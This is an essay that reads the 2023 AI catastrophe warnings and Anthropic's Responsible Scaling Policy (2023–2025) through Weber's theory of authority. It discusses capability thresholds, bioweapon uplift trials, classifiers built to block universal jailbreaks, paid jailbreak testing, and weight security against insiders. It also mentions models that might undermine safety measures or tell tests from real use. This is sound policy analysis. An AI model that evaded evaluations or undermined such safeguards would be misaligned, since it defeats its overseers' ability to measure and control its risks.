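# AI Safety Frameworks and Government AI Institutes as Weberian Legal-Rational Authority

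## Weber's types of authority and the AI warnings of 2023

AI safety frameworks are published documents in which AI companies explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Government AI institutes are public bodies that test such models and advise officials on the results. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, a few months after scientists, executives and campaigners publicly warned that AI might cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Companies began publishing frameworks that same autumn, and legislators in the European Union, California and New York later passed laws addressing some of these risks.

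In these documents, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers train it by running a very large computation that adjusts its internal numbers to fit data, and they deploy it by letting other people use it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described a superficially similar change, in which the followers of an exceptional person turn their trust in him into lasting rules, posts and customs. He called this routinization. Weber had prophets and warlords in mind, so applying his account to company policies on machine learning is an interpretation, and the documents may not support it. The account is still useful for examining what people keep of a warning when they turn it into a procedure. They might keep the concern with catastrophe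 and leave out the demand to stop, for instance, or soften both.

### Why people obey

People obey commands out of habit, fear or calculation. Weber (1922) argued in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that rulers never rely on these motives alone but also try to cultivate a belief that their rule is legitimate. He classified authority by what people believe makes it legitimate.

Under legal authority, which later writers usually call legal-rational, people obey an impersonal order of enacted rules. They obey an official because the rules created his office, and only within its powers. Under traditional authority, they owe loyalty to a person, such as a patriarch or a prince, whose position is sacred by custom. Under charismatic authority, they follow a leader because they trust his revelation, his heroism or his example. Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) lists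 the prophet first among charismatic rulers, followed by the elected warlord, the demagogue and the party leader.

Weber defined charisma by how followers regard a leader, whether or not the leader deserves it. He included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler, and he insisted that sociologists treat such a figure on the same level as the heroes and saviours whom everyone admires. The same neutrality has to apply to warnings about AI. Calling a warning prophetic describes the kind of claim the speaker makes on the listener, and the speaker may well be right.

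Weber's prophet announces a doctrine or command on the authority of a personal mission only, whereas a priest speaks for an established cult that trained and pays him. In Weber's words, the prophet "preaches, creates, or demands new obligations", and his formula is "It is written . . . , but I say unto you". He summons disciples to help him because of their own gifts. They have no career or fixed area of responsibility, and they live on donations. By extension, a prophetic warning combines a public forecast of catastrophe with a demand for changed conduct, and its credibility rests on the speaker's own insight or standing.

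Weber called this kind of authority irrational because no rule governs it, not because he thought it foolish. The essay *Max Weber's Theory of Charisma* shows how far he broke with many "enlightened" writers by regarding the modern Western form of rationality as one among several.

### How charisma becomes routine

Charismatic authority lasts only as long as followers believe in the leader. Weber observed that a leader's authority is likely to disappear if he goes without success for long, and above all if his leadership brings his followers no benefit. Weber's example was the Chinese emperor, whose subjects took a drought or flood as a sign that he lacked the required virtue. The emperor then had to do public penance and might have to abdicate.

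Somebody who warns of a future catastrophe has an odd version of this problem. The proof of the warning is the catastrophe. If people heed the warning and the disaster stays away, the warner has nothing to show for it, and sceptics can say that the danger was never there. If the disaster comes, the proof arrives too late to help anyone. So a warner of this sort has more reason than a general or a healer to look for support that does not depend on a visible sign, and tests, thresholds and published procedures are one place to find it. (This is an inference from Weber's account; he did not discuss the case.)

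The encyclopedia entry *Charisma, Routinization of* quotes Weber's conclusion that charismatic relations must become "traditionalized or rationalized, or a combination of both" to last.

It starts because the followers want their community to continue, both for its ideals and for what they get from it. The leader's staff want this even more, and they also want secure positions and regular incomes so that they can live normally. Few people can live on gifts all their lives, especially if they have families to support.

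These interests become visible when the leader dies or withdraws and must be replaced. Weber listed several solutions. The followers may search for a new leader who bears certain marks, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a Dalai Lama; they may consult an oracle; the old leader or his staff may name a successor; or charisma may pass by blood or by ritual. In each case, legitimacy that used to rest on personal recognition now rests partly on a procedure. Those who search for a child with the right marks are already applying criteria, and the child's legitimacy depends partly on whether they applied them correctly.

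Next, people come to ascribe charisma to a family or an institution rather than to one person. Heller, in *Depersonalized Charisma in Institutional History*, treats this intermediate stage as the precondition of routinization. Swatos, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, describes the best-known form, the charisma of office, in which believers hold that a priest's ordination makes his acts holy whatever his moral character. The staff then set entry requirements, train recruits, divide up the tasks, and turn donations into stipends or salaries. Authority becomes traditional if they justify the resulting order by saying that it has always been so, and legal-rational if they justify it by pointing to enacted rules. Swatos notes that real structures usually mix the two.

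If Weber was right that staff want secure positions, the people who turn a warning about AI into rules should tend to keep the parts that need a continuing staff and drop the parts that would end development. Rules that require repeated testing, reporting and review create lasting work, while a ban on building the AI systems in question would leave work only for inspectors. But the same outcome would follow if testing were the most that companies or parliaments would accept. Distinguishing the two explanations requires details from the cases.

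### The marks of rules and offices

In Weber's account, an organisation with legal-rational authority works continuously and according to rules. Each office has a defined jurisdiction, made up of its duties, the powers needed to perform them, and clearly stated means of compulsion with conditions for their use. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal upwards. Officials qualify by technical training, receive a fixed salary and can expect promotion. They do not own the office or its equipment, and they must account for what they use. They put decisions and rules in writing, even when they first discuss a matter aloud, and the files remain after the officials leave.

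Legal-rational authority rests on impersonality. Parsons (1947), in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, explained that its rules apply to everyone who meets their criteria and that officials must ignore everything else about the person they are dealing with. Weber thought this arrangement was more precise, stable and reliable than any other, chiefly because it uses technical knowledge, and also because both the people in charge and the people who deal with them can predict what it will do.

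Weber expected to find this structure in private firms, parties and churches as well as in the state, so an AI company's policy can qualify. He also remarked that some administrative organs have no powers of compulsion, so the structure can also include a testing institute that can only ask for access to a model.

The remaining qualification is that every bureaucracy has an element at its head that is not bureaucratic. Weber saw that ministers, presidents and managing directors do not owe their posts to rules and examinations, though the officials below them may. He compared the entrepreneur's hold on his position to a monarch's. In an AI company, the chief executive or the board may make the final decision on whether to release a model, and neither owes that position to the safety framework. On Weber's account, a group that enacts rules can claim obedience to them at least from its own members,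 and in a company the leadership enacts the rules.

### Two tensions inside the rules

Weber distinguished formal from substantive rationality. In economic life, Parsons explained, formal rationality is the extent to which people can calculate accurately and act on the result. Substantive rationality is the extent to which the outcome meets some standard of value, such as providing a population with what it needs by acceptable means. A market with money prices is highly rational in the formal sense, but it responds to what people can pay for, and those in need may lack the money. Weber thought the two kinds of rationality were in deep conflict, because the conditions that allow the most exact calculation (free competition, strict discipline in the workplace, secure property) also offend many people's sense of what is right. There is the same conflict in law, where Parsons listed formalism's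 offense to popular feelings about justice among the obstacles to legal-rational authority.

Applied to AI, formal rationality would mean that two competent officials who apply the same rule to the same model reach the same answer, and that a company can predict the answer before it spends the money. Substantive rationality would mean that the models people build and release do not cause a catastrophe. The two can diverge, because a model may pass every listed test and still be dangerous in a way the tests don't cover. An experienced official with wide discretion might catch the danger, but nobody could predict or easily check that official's decisions. Exact thresholds are therefore a real improvement to a framework by Weber's standards, but their exactness is little evidence that they are set at the right level.

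Weber's other distinction, from the end of the 1919 lecture, is between an ethic of conviction and an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the first does what principle requires and does not hold himself to account for the results, while someone who follows the second answers for the foreseeable results of his actions. Weber added that conviction does not mean irresponsibility, and that responsibility does not mean unprincipled opportunism, but he believed that the two ethics start from irreconcilable maxims.

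Weber's distinction between conviction and responsibility does not really separate the people who demand a halt to AI development from the people who draft procedures. Those who want a halt mostly argue from consequences, since they expect a disaster and want to prevent it. The difference shows only when the demand has no chance of success. One person then accepts a weaker measure because it lowers the danger somewhat, and another rejects it because it will reassure the public while the danger grows. Both can claim to be acting responsibly. Which of them is right depends on whether the weaker measure reduces the risk, and Weber's categories cannot settle that.

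### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, dated its open letter 22 March 2023. The letter became public a week later, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, according to the institute's copy from that date.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) warns of several harms. It asks whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. The first two are social and economic harms, much more ordinary than the worst, which is close to extinction.

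The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They added that they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

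To support their case, the signatories cited research and warnings from the AI laboratories themselves. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come. The names on the letter also lent it credibility. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), headed the list, followed by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. In answers published two days after the release, the Future of Life Institute (2023) again appealed to the "world's leading AI scientists" who had signed, but conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with the text and that pranksters had added false names before publication.

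Much of this does not fit the picture of a prophet. The signatories explicitly asked for auditors, regulators and protocols, which are instruments of legal-rational authority. They also objected to personal power, writing that decisions of this size must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". The urgency and the call to stop a profitable activity immediately are still prophetic.

### Yudkowsky in Time

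Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter. On the day it became public, *Time* published his article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down". In a post with the same title, the technology site Slashdot described him as a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence (making an AI with broadly human-level abilities pursue what people intend). Slashdot also said that many regard him as a founder of the field.

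Yudkowsky argued that if anyone built an AI much more intelligent than humans under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He therefore wanted a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted it to be indefinite because he thought that the technical problem was nowhere near solved and that a six-month pause would not change this. Under his proposal, states would shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap over time, and track chip sales. They would also be willing to enforce these rules with an air strike on a rogue data centre.

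Yudkowsky based his claim to be believed on an argument and on having spent his life on it. He held no public office, and the standing that Slashdot reported came from recognition by other people in a field he had helped to start. His text comes closest of the 2023 texts to Weber's charismatic type, but the fit is loose because he gave reasons and invited readers to check them. Weber also held that when two charismatic claims collide, in principle only one side can be right and the other has committed a wrong. Yudkowsky instead wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and Nate Soares, the executive director of his institute, had signed the letter calling for one.

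### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 people had signed it by then, according to Fortune (2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among them and are listed near the top of the statement.

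The sentence names extinction and no other harm. It contains no demand to stop or to take any other particular action, gives no date, and assigns no task to companies or governments. The Center wanted to open discussion and create common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". He went a little further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), saying that it was not too early to put guardrails in place and set up institutions. The organisers of the warning thus had institutions on their agenda before any company had published a framework.

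The statement relied almost entirely on its signatories to persuade readers. The Center for AI Safety said they included three Turing Award winners, the two most cited computer scientists, people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The statement was a single sentence with no room for an argument, so readers had to trust the signatories or look elsewhere for reasons.

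Their position invited suspicion. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a product that might end the world is also very powerful. Weber would have found their position awkward for a different reason. He thought that purely charismatic leaders despise regular income from continuous business, and these signatories ran competing businesses that sold what they were warning about. This does not make them insincere, but it means they could act on their own warning without asking anyone, which a prophet outside the industry cannot do.

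Between March and May the warning had changed shape. Bengio, Russell and several others signed both texts, so the circle of speakers overlapped. The range of harms shrank to the most extreme one, and the pause vanished. The prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed in March include three research scientists from DeepMind and no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic; all three chief executives signed in May. It seems fair to infer that leaving out the pause made their signatures possible, although neither text gives direct evidence of it. This matters for everything that came later. If a company framework speaks of catastrophe and lacks a general halt, its drafters may have dropped nothing. They may have started from the May sentence, which had no halt to drop. (The demand itself survived outside the companies and came back in 2025 as a call to prohibit superintelligence.)

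### Questions to put to a rule

Weber's marks of legal-rational authority turn into practical questions about any document that claims to have codified these warnings.

A rule needs a trigger that officials can recognise without asking the prophet. In AI frameworks this is usually a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It matters greatly whether crossing the threshold requires a stop, an extra safeguard or only a report. Weber's offices have defined jurisdictions, so one can ask who decides that the threshold has been crossed. His officials also keep files and answer to a supervisor, which raises the questions of who checks the decision and whether the checker depends on the person checked. Since Weber's offices have stated means of compulsion, one can also ask what penalty follows a breach. Finally, people who enact a rule can usually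 change it, so it matters who holds that power. A company that can rewrite its threshold just before a model crosses it is bound by the rule only for as long as it wishes to be.

The 2023 texts themselves give these answers:

| | Future of Life Institute | Yudkowsky | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule? | Training a system "more powerful than GPT-4" | Training above a ceiling on computing power | Nothing stated |
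| What must follow? | A pause of at least six months, and shared protocols | An indefinite worldwide halt | Priority for the risk, with no act named |
| Who decides? | The laboratories; governments if they delay | Governments, by agreement | Nobody named |
| Who checks? | Independent outside experts | Governments, partly by tracking chips | Nobody named |
| What does a breach cost? | A government moratorium; liability for harm | Force, if need be | Nothing stated |
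| Who may change the rule? | Nobody named | Nobody named, though the ceiling should fall | Nobody named |

The table slightly overstates how bureaucratic the first two texts are. In March 2023 there was no agreed measure of how powerful a model was, so any laboratory could have disputed whether its model was "more powerful than GPT-4". Yudkowsky's ceiling on computing power is far easier to measure, which makes it the more bureaucratic of the two triggers. Neither text specifies who could end or amend the restriction.

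### Where the reading may fail

The most serious difficulty with calling the 2023 warners charismatic authorities is that Weber reserved the word authority for relations in which some people give commands and others obey them. He excluded mere influence, including the influence that comes from skill in discussion. The warners could not command anyone by open letter. They had readers, and perhaps admirers, and at most they could hope to persuade those who did hold authority. "Charismatic authority" therefore applies to them only if the term is stretched to cover trust as well as obedience, and anyone who uses it this way should say so.

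Many of the signatories were also trained scientists with professorships, prizes and long publication records. In Weber's scheme, technical training qualifies people for office under legal-rational authority. A professional body grants the Turing Award through its own procedures, so the award is not the kind of proof, such as a miracle, that supports charismatic authority. One could object that the prize was for past work on learning algorithms and that nobody has examined or certified skill at forecasting extinction, so people who believed the forecast were extending their trust from one subject to another. This objection has some merit, but it applies to most expert warnings, including those on climate and pandemics, and we may not learn much about AI from a concept that covers all of them.

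The sequence also fits Weber's account poorly. In that account, disciples build offices after the founder has gone, but in 2023 the organisers of the warnings already had offices, staff and mailing lists. Some of the people who signed in May also ran the companies that published safety frameworks later in the year. Weber would not have counted this as a refutation. He said that his types hardly ever occur pure in history, and that he was very far from thinking the whole of reality would fit into them. Their purpose was to measure how close a case comes to them. That defence is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any mismatch. The Weberian reading is useful only where it helps us see something in the documents that a plain chronology would not show.

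A rival explanation treats the frameworks as ordinary safety engineering applied to a new product, with no role for charismatic authority. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants wrote threshold rules, assigned responsible officers and commissioned outside audits long before 2023, and the AI frameworks could have been based on these practices. Anthropic, for example, modeled its framework on biosafety levels, the graded containment rules of biological laboratories. This probably explains the frameworks' form, but it explains their subject less well. Safety engineers usually begin from accidents that have happened and failures they can count, whereas the frameworks concentrate on mass casualties and loss of control, for which there was no such record. The warnings of 2023 are the likelier source of that focus.

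## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect on 19 September 2023, less than four months after its chief executive signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Scaling here means making AI systems more capable by training them with more computing power or improving the algorithms. The policy applies to future versions of Claude, the company's family of language models, and covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as devastation that an AI model directly causes, that would not have happened without the model, and that is on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

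That definition sets a much lower bar than the warning in May, which named only extinction. It covers disasters on a scale that societies have lived through, though a footnote adds that the worst cases could be much more severe. But it excludes harms in which AI plays only an indirect part through wider social change, so much of what worried the signatories of the March letter, such as the loss of fulfilling jobs, falls outside the policy. Anthropic said it addressed misinformation and effects on society in other work.

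Anthropic took the format from outside the company, crediting the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit, now called METR, that specialised in testing whether models could copy themselves and act on their own. In its launch announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the broader framework and for helping with the evaluations of autonomous abilities. METR's own post on the framework is dated 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. METR's role was advisory, and version 1.0 gave it no power to inspect or overrule the company.

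### Levels modelled on biosafety

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Each ASL pairs a description of what a model can do with a set of safeguards. ASL-1 is for plainly harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous ability but are too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows a low-level ability to operate autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

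The safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment measures limit the harm people can do by using a model, for example by blocking dangerous requests. Containment measures deal with the danger of merely possessing a model. They mostly protect its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Anthropic promised to have the containment measures ready before it trained an ASL-3 model and the deployment measures ready before it released one.

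A promise of this form is an if-then commitment, in which a stated safeguard follows if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic therefore stated in bold type that it would pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

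Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with biosafety does not hold at the upper levels. The higher ASLs are for systems that nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels are for particular pathogens that exist today. A laboratory usually knows which organism it has, but a developer has to test its model to find out which level it needs, so the policy depends on tests far more than a biosafety manual does.

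### From a fear to a threshold

Anthropic's most developed rules address the long-standing worry that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Version 1.0 lays out three steps. The company first writes a threat model, which specifies the attacker, goal, method and target, and how likely and deadly the attack would be. It then identifies which improvements in a model's abilities would raise that risk beyond an acceptable level. Finally, it looks for measurable signs that a model has those abilities or will have them after further scaling. Biosecurity experts were to help with the first two steps. Anthropic conceded "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer", including which threat models were right and how much added risk mattered.

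Anthropic's baseline for added risk was the risk that already came from sources such as search engines and textbooks. The policy therefore measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline. It explained in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make it acceptable for its own model to pose one, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Without this exclusion, marginal risk is easy to abuse. If each developer compares its new model with the last one on the market, every step can look small while the total risk keeps growing.

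Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), released in October 2024, made the threshold more specific. A model crossed it if the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would judge this by comparing what such people could do with full access to the model and what they could do with online resources as of 2023. They would have funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Fixing the baseline at 2023 keeps it from rising as better models reach the public.

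By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the threshold was called CBRN-3, and a higher one, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The thresholds still left much to judgement. According to the footnotes, Anthropic was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, so it kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share with bodies such as the government AI institutes. Outsiders can therefore read the rule but cannot check exactly what would trigger it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the list secret, since publishing it would help attackers, but Weber thought bureaucracies were predictable partly because their rules were known.

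The autonomy trigger in version 1.0 was much more exact. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a program that would spread to other poorly protected computers on a closed network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it triggered the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. This left evaluators little room to disagree about the result. But in version 2.0 Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and it reduced the trigger to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had set its most precise rule at what it later considered the wrong level, a small example of the conflict between formal and substantive rationality.

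### What a positive test required

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. It designed the tests so that a model that just triggered one should still need roughly six times more effective compute to become dangerous, and so could not go from safe to dangerous within a single fourfold increase.

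If a model triggered a test and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and analyse the model. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it had to write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the danger point, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that point, staff would restrict access to the weights, and senior people, including the chief executive, would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and customers would keep access to the models they already had.

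Anthropic dropped much of this procedure a year later, in version 2.0 of the policy (October 2024). It removed the sixfold buffer because the science could not support so precise a figure, and doubled the three-month interval to six months. It also replaced the fixed tests with a written argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. This idea came from the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that engineers use to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The change makes the procedure less predictable, but it also places the burden of proof on the company, because Anthropic undertook to treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever it could not make the argument. An ambiguous result, which might have let a model through under a fixed test, therefore became a reason for more protection.

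### The offices and their first year

Version 1.0 created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who would ensure that the company carried out its commitments. The officer was to report any deficiencies every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Version 2.0 expanded the officer's jurisdiction to include proposing policy changes, approving training and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts, receiving reports of non-compliance and interpreting the policy where it was unclear.

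The role of Responsible Scaling Officer closely resembles one of Weber's offices, with defined duties, written reports and a superior. But one person now helped to draft the rules, interpreted them, applied them and heard complaints about breaches, although complaints about the officer could go to the board. The officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the chief executive's position did not come from the policy. The board could amend the rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic planned to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether the results were safe. Breaches carried no outside penalty. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, noted that the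 United States had no binding rules for frontier AI and that plans like this one remained voluntary.

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists a few failures from the first year. One round of evaluations was three days late. The company changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, though the policy could be read as requiring an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they might have underestimated the model's abilities. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these failures created minimal risk at most.

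Anthropic recorded a delay of three days, which suggests that it takes its own rules fairly seriously and that the policy was not only for show. The missing buffer is a worse sign, because Anthropic had promised a safety margin that nobody knew how to measure. Sociologists call this kind of gap between an organisation's formal rules and its practice decoupling. Anthropic closed the gap by changing the rule. It also changed the testing interval, explaining that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. Both changes are defensible, but both fitted the policy to Anthropic's existing practice.

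### Testing Claude Opus 4

The bioweapons threshold first had a practical effect in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. In the system card for the Claude 4 models, its public report on testing them, Anthropic described a trial in which participants worked through, in writing, the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. A control group scored 25% on average, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and those with access to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53. In its threat analysis, Anthropic considered an increase of 2.8 times or less acceptable and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk.

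The other biological tests pointed in several directions:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Multiple-choice virology questions | The expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as an earlier model already was |
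| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | No design managed both |
| Long conversations with biosecurity experts | None fixed | Substantially more risk in some steps, along with critical errors |

On the acquisition trial alone, Opus 4 was within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered the result close enough that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3". It cleared Sonnet 4, whose factor was 1.70. Anthropic applied the burden of proof as intended in version 2.0, resolving the doubt about Opus 4 in favor of the outcome less convenient for the company.

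Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both of the trial's averages, 25% and 63%. If those margins express uncertainty about the averages, the true ratio between them could be well under 2 or over 5, and the choice between 2.8 and 5 as a cut-off matters less than it seems. Every participant also made critical failures. A written plan is, as Anthropic acknowledged, a weak substitute for carrying one out, which takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. These omissions suggest that the trial overstates the danger, but a real attacker might have more time or question the model more skilfully. Nobody has measured how much Opus 4 would raise the chance of an actual attack, and there is no obvious way to do so.

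Other developers were in a similar position. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. They also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes it harder to show that a dangerous ability is absent.

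### The safeguards of May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution. The company had not determined that the model needed the protections and said it might return to ASL-2 if further study showed they were unnecessary.

Experts had told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long series of difficult steps, any of which can fail, so an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. One leaked fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent, matters much less than a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats a model's restrictions. Anthropic therefore trained separate language models, called classifiers, to screen users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material as it appears. It also paid outsiders to look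 for universal jailbreaks. They and other testers found a small number that might have worked, and the company said it had found effective fixes. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need time to copy them under this limit. Another control requires a second person to approve each request for access. In the policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks, and 5.2% did at launch. The company said it was not offering "total assurance" against the threats it had in mind.

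Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, the same month that Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 requirements. It changed those requirements by rewording a footnote, which Anthropic called a minor revision. Of the insiders who might steal model weights, the security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new text excludes every "sophisticated" insider, and Anthropic defined the term to include anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. The drafters may have noticed that Anthropic had promised more than a company of its size could deliver, or they may have lowered the standard to what was ready in time for the launch. Anthropic published the change, as its rules required, but its explanation does not settle which it was.

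### Two exceptions

Under version 1.0, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". It imagined a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

Version 2.0 included a different clause in a footnote. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the United States government to regulate.

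The newer exception is much easier to trigger. The other party can be an ordinary competitor, the catastrophe need not be imminent, and Anthropic need not consult any government before it acts. In 2023 Anthropic justified its exception by arguing that more powerful AI might be needed for defence. In 2024 it argued instead from marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add in a world where a rival had already behaved badly. This is very close to the reasoning rejected in the 2023 footnote on baselines, although that footnote dealt with classifying models rather than the strength of safeguards.

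There is a serious argument for the clause. If a careless rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful company that holds back may lose money and influence without making anyone safer. But every company can say the same about the others, and each can truthfully describe its own contribution as small. The clause would also apply when competition was most intense, which is when a promise to hold back would be most burdensome and most important. Anthropic kept the clause in version 2.2, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

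### Whether a conditional pause is a demand to stop

People who took catastrophic risk seriously disagreed in 2023 about what responsible scaling policies (RSPs) amounted to. Evan Hubinger titled a post "RSPs are pauses done right", Siméon Campos titled his "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", and Holden Karnofsky titled his "We're Not Ready". Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy gives some support to both Hubinger's description and Campos's.

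The March letter asked every laboratory to stop together for at least six months and write safety protocols during the pause. Anthropic's policy bound only Anthropic, which would keep building until a test showed danger, and then stop only if its safeguards were not ready. The letter's trigger was a system more powerful than GPT-4, which was only slightly beyond the best existing model. No one knew how much more capable a model would have to be to reach the ASL-3 trigger, though Anthropic thought the next generation might reach it. The company wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development" but to make it safe to use these models.

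Read literally, version 1.0 could have required a very long halt. Anthropic expected that the higher levels might require positive evidence that a model was safe, and it said such evidence was generally impossible to produce at the time. Its sketch of ASL-4 included an argument that the models would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. If models had reached that level before researchers could produce the evidence, the company would have had to stop until they could. The conditional pause would then have come close to Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium, with the important difference that it would have applied to only one firm. A conditional promise may also win over people who don't expect a disaster, since they can accept it and bet that the condition will never arise.

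However, Anthropic controlled every part of the condition for pausing. It chose the tests, decided what the results meant, could redefine the levels, and had not yet written the most demanding ones. Version 2.0 also made the pause less prominent. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. It would withdraw the model or delete the weights only if those measures failed, and it thought this would rarely be necessary. The policy still firmly barred the company from training a model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

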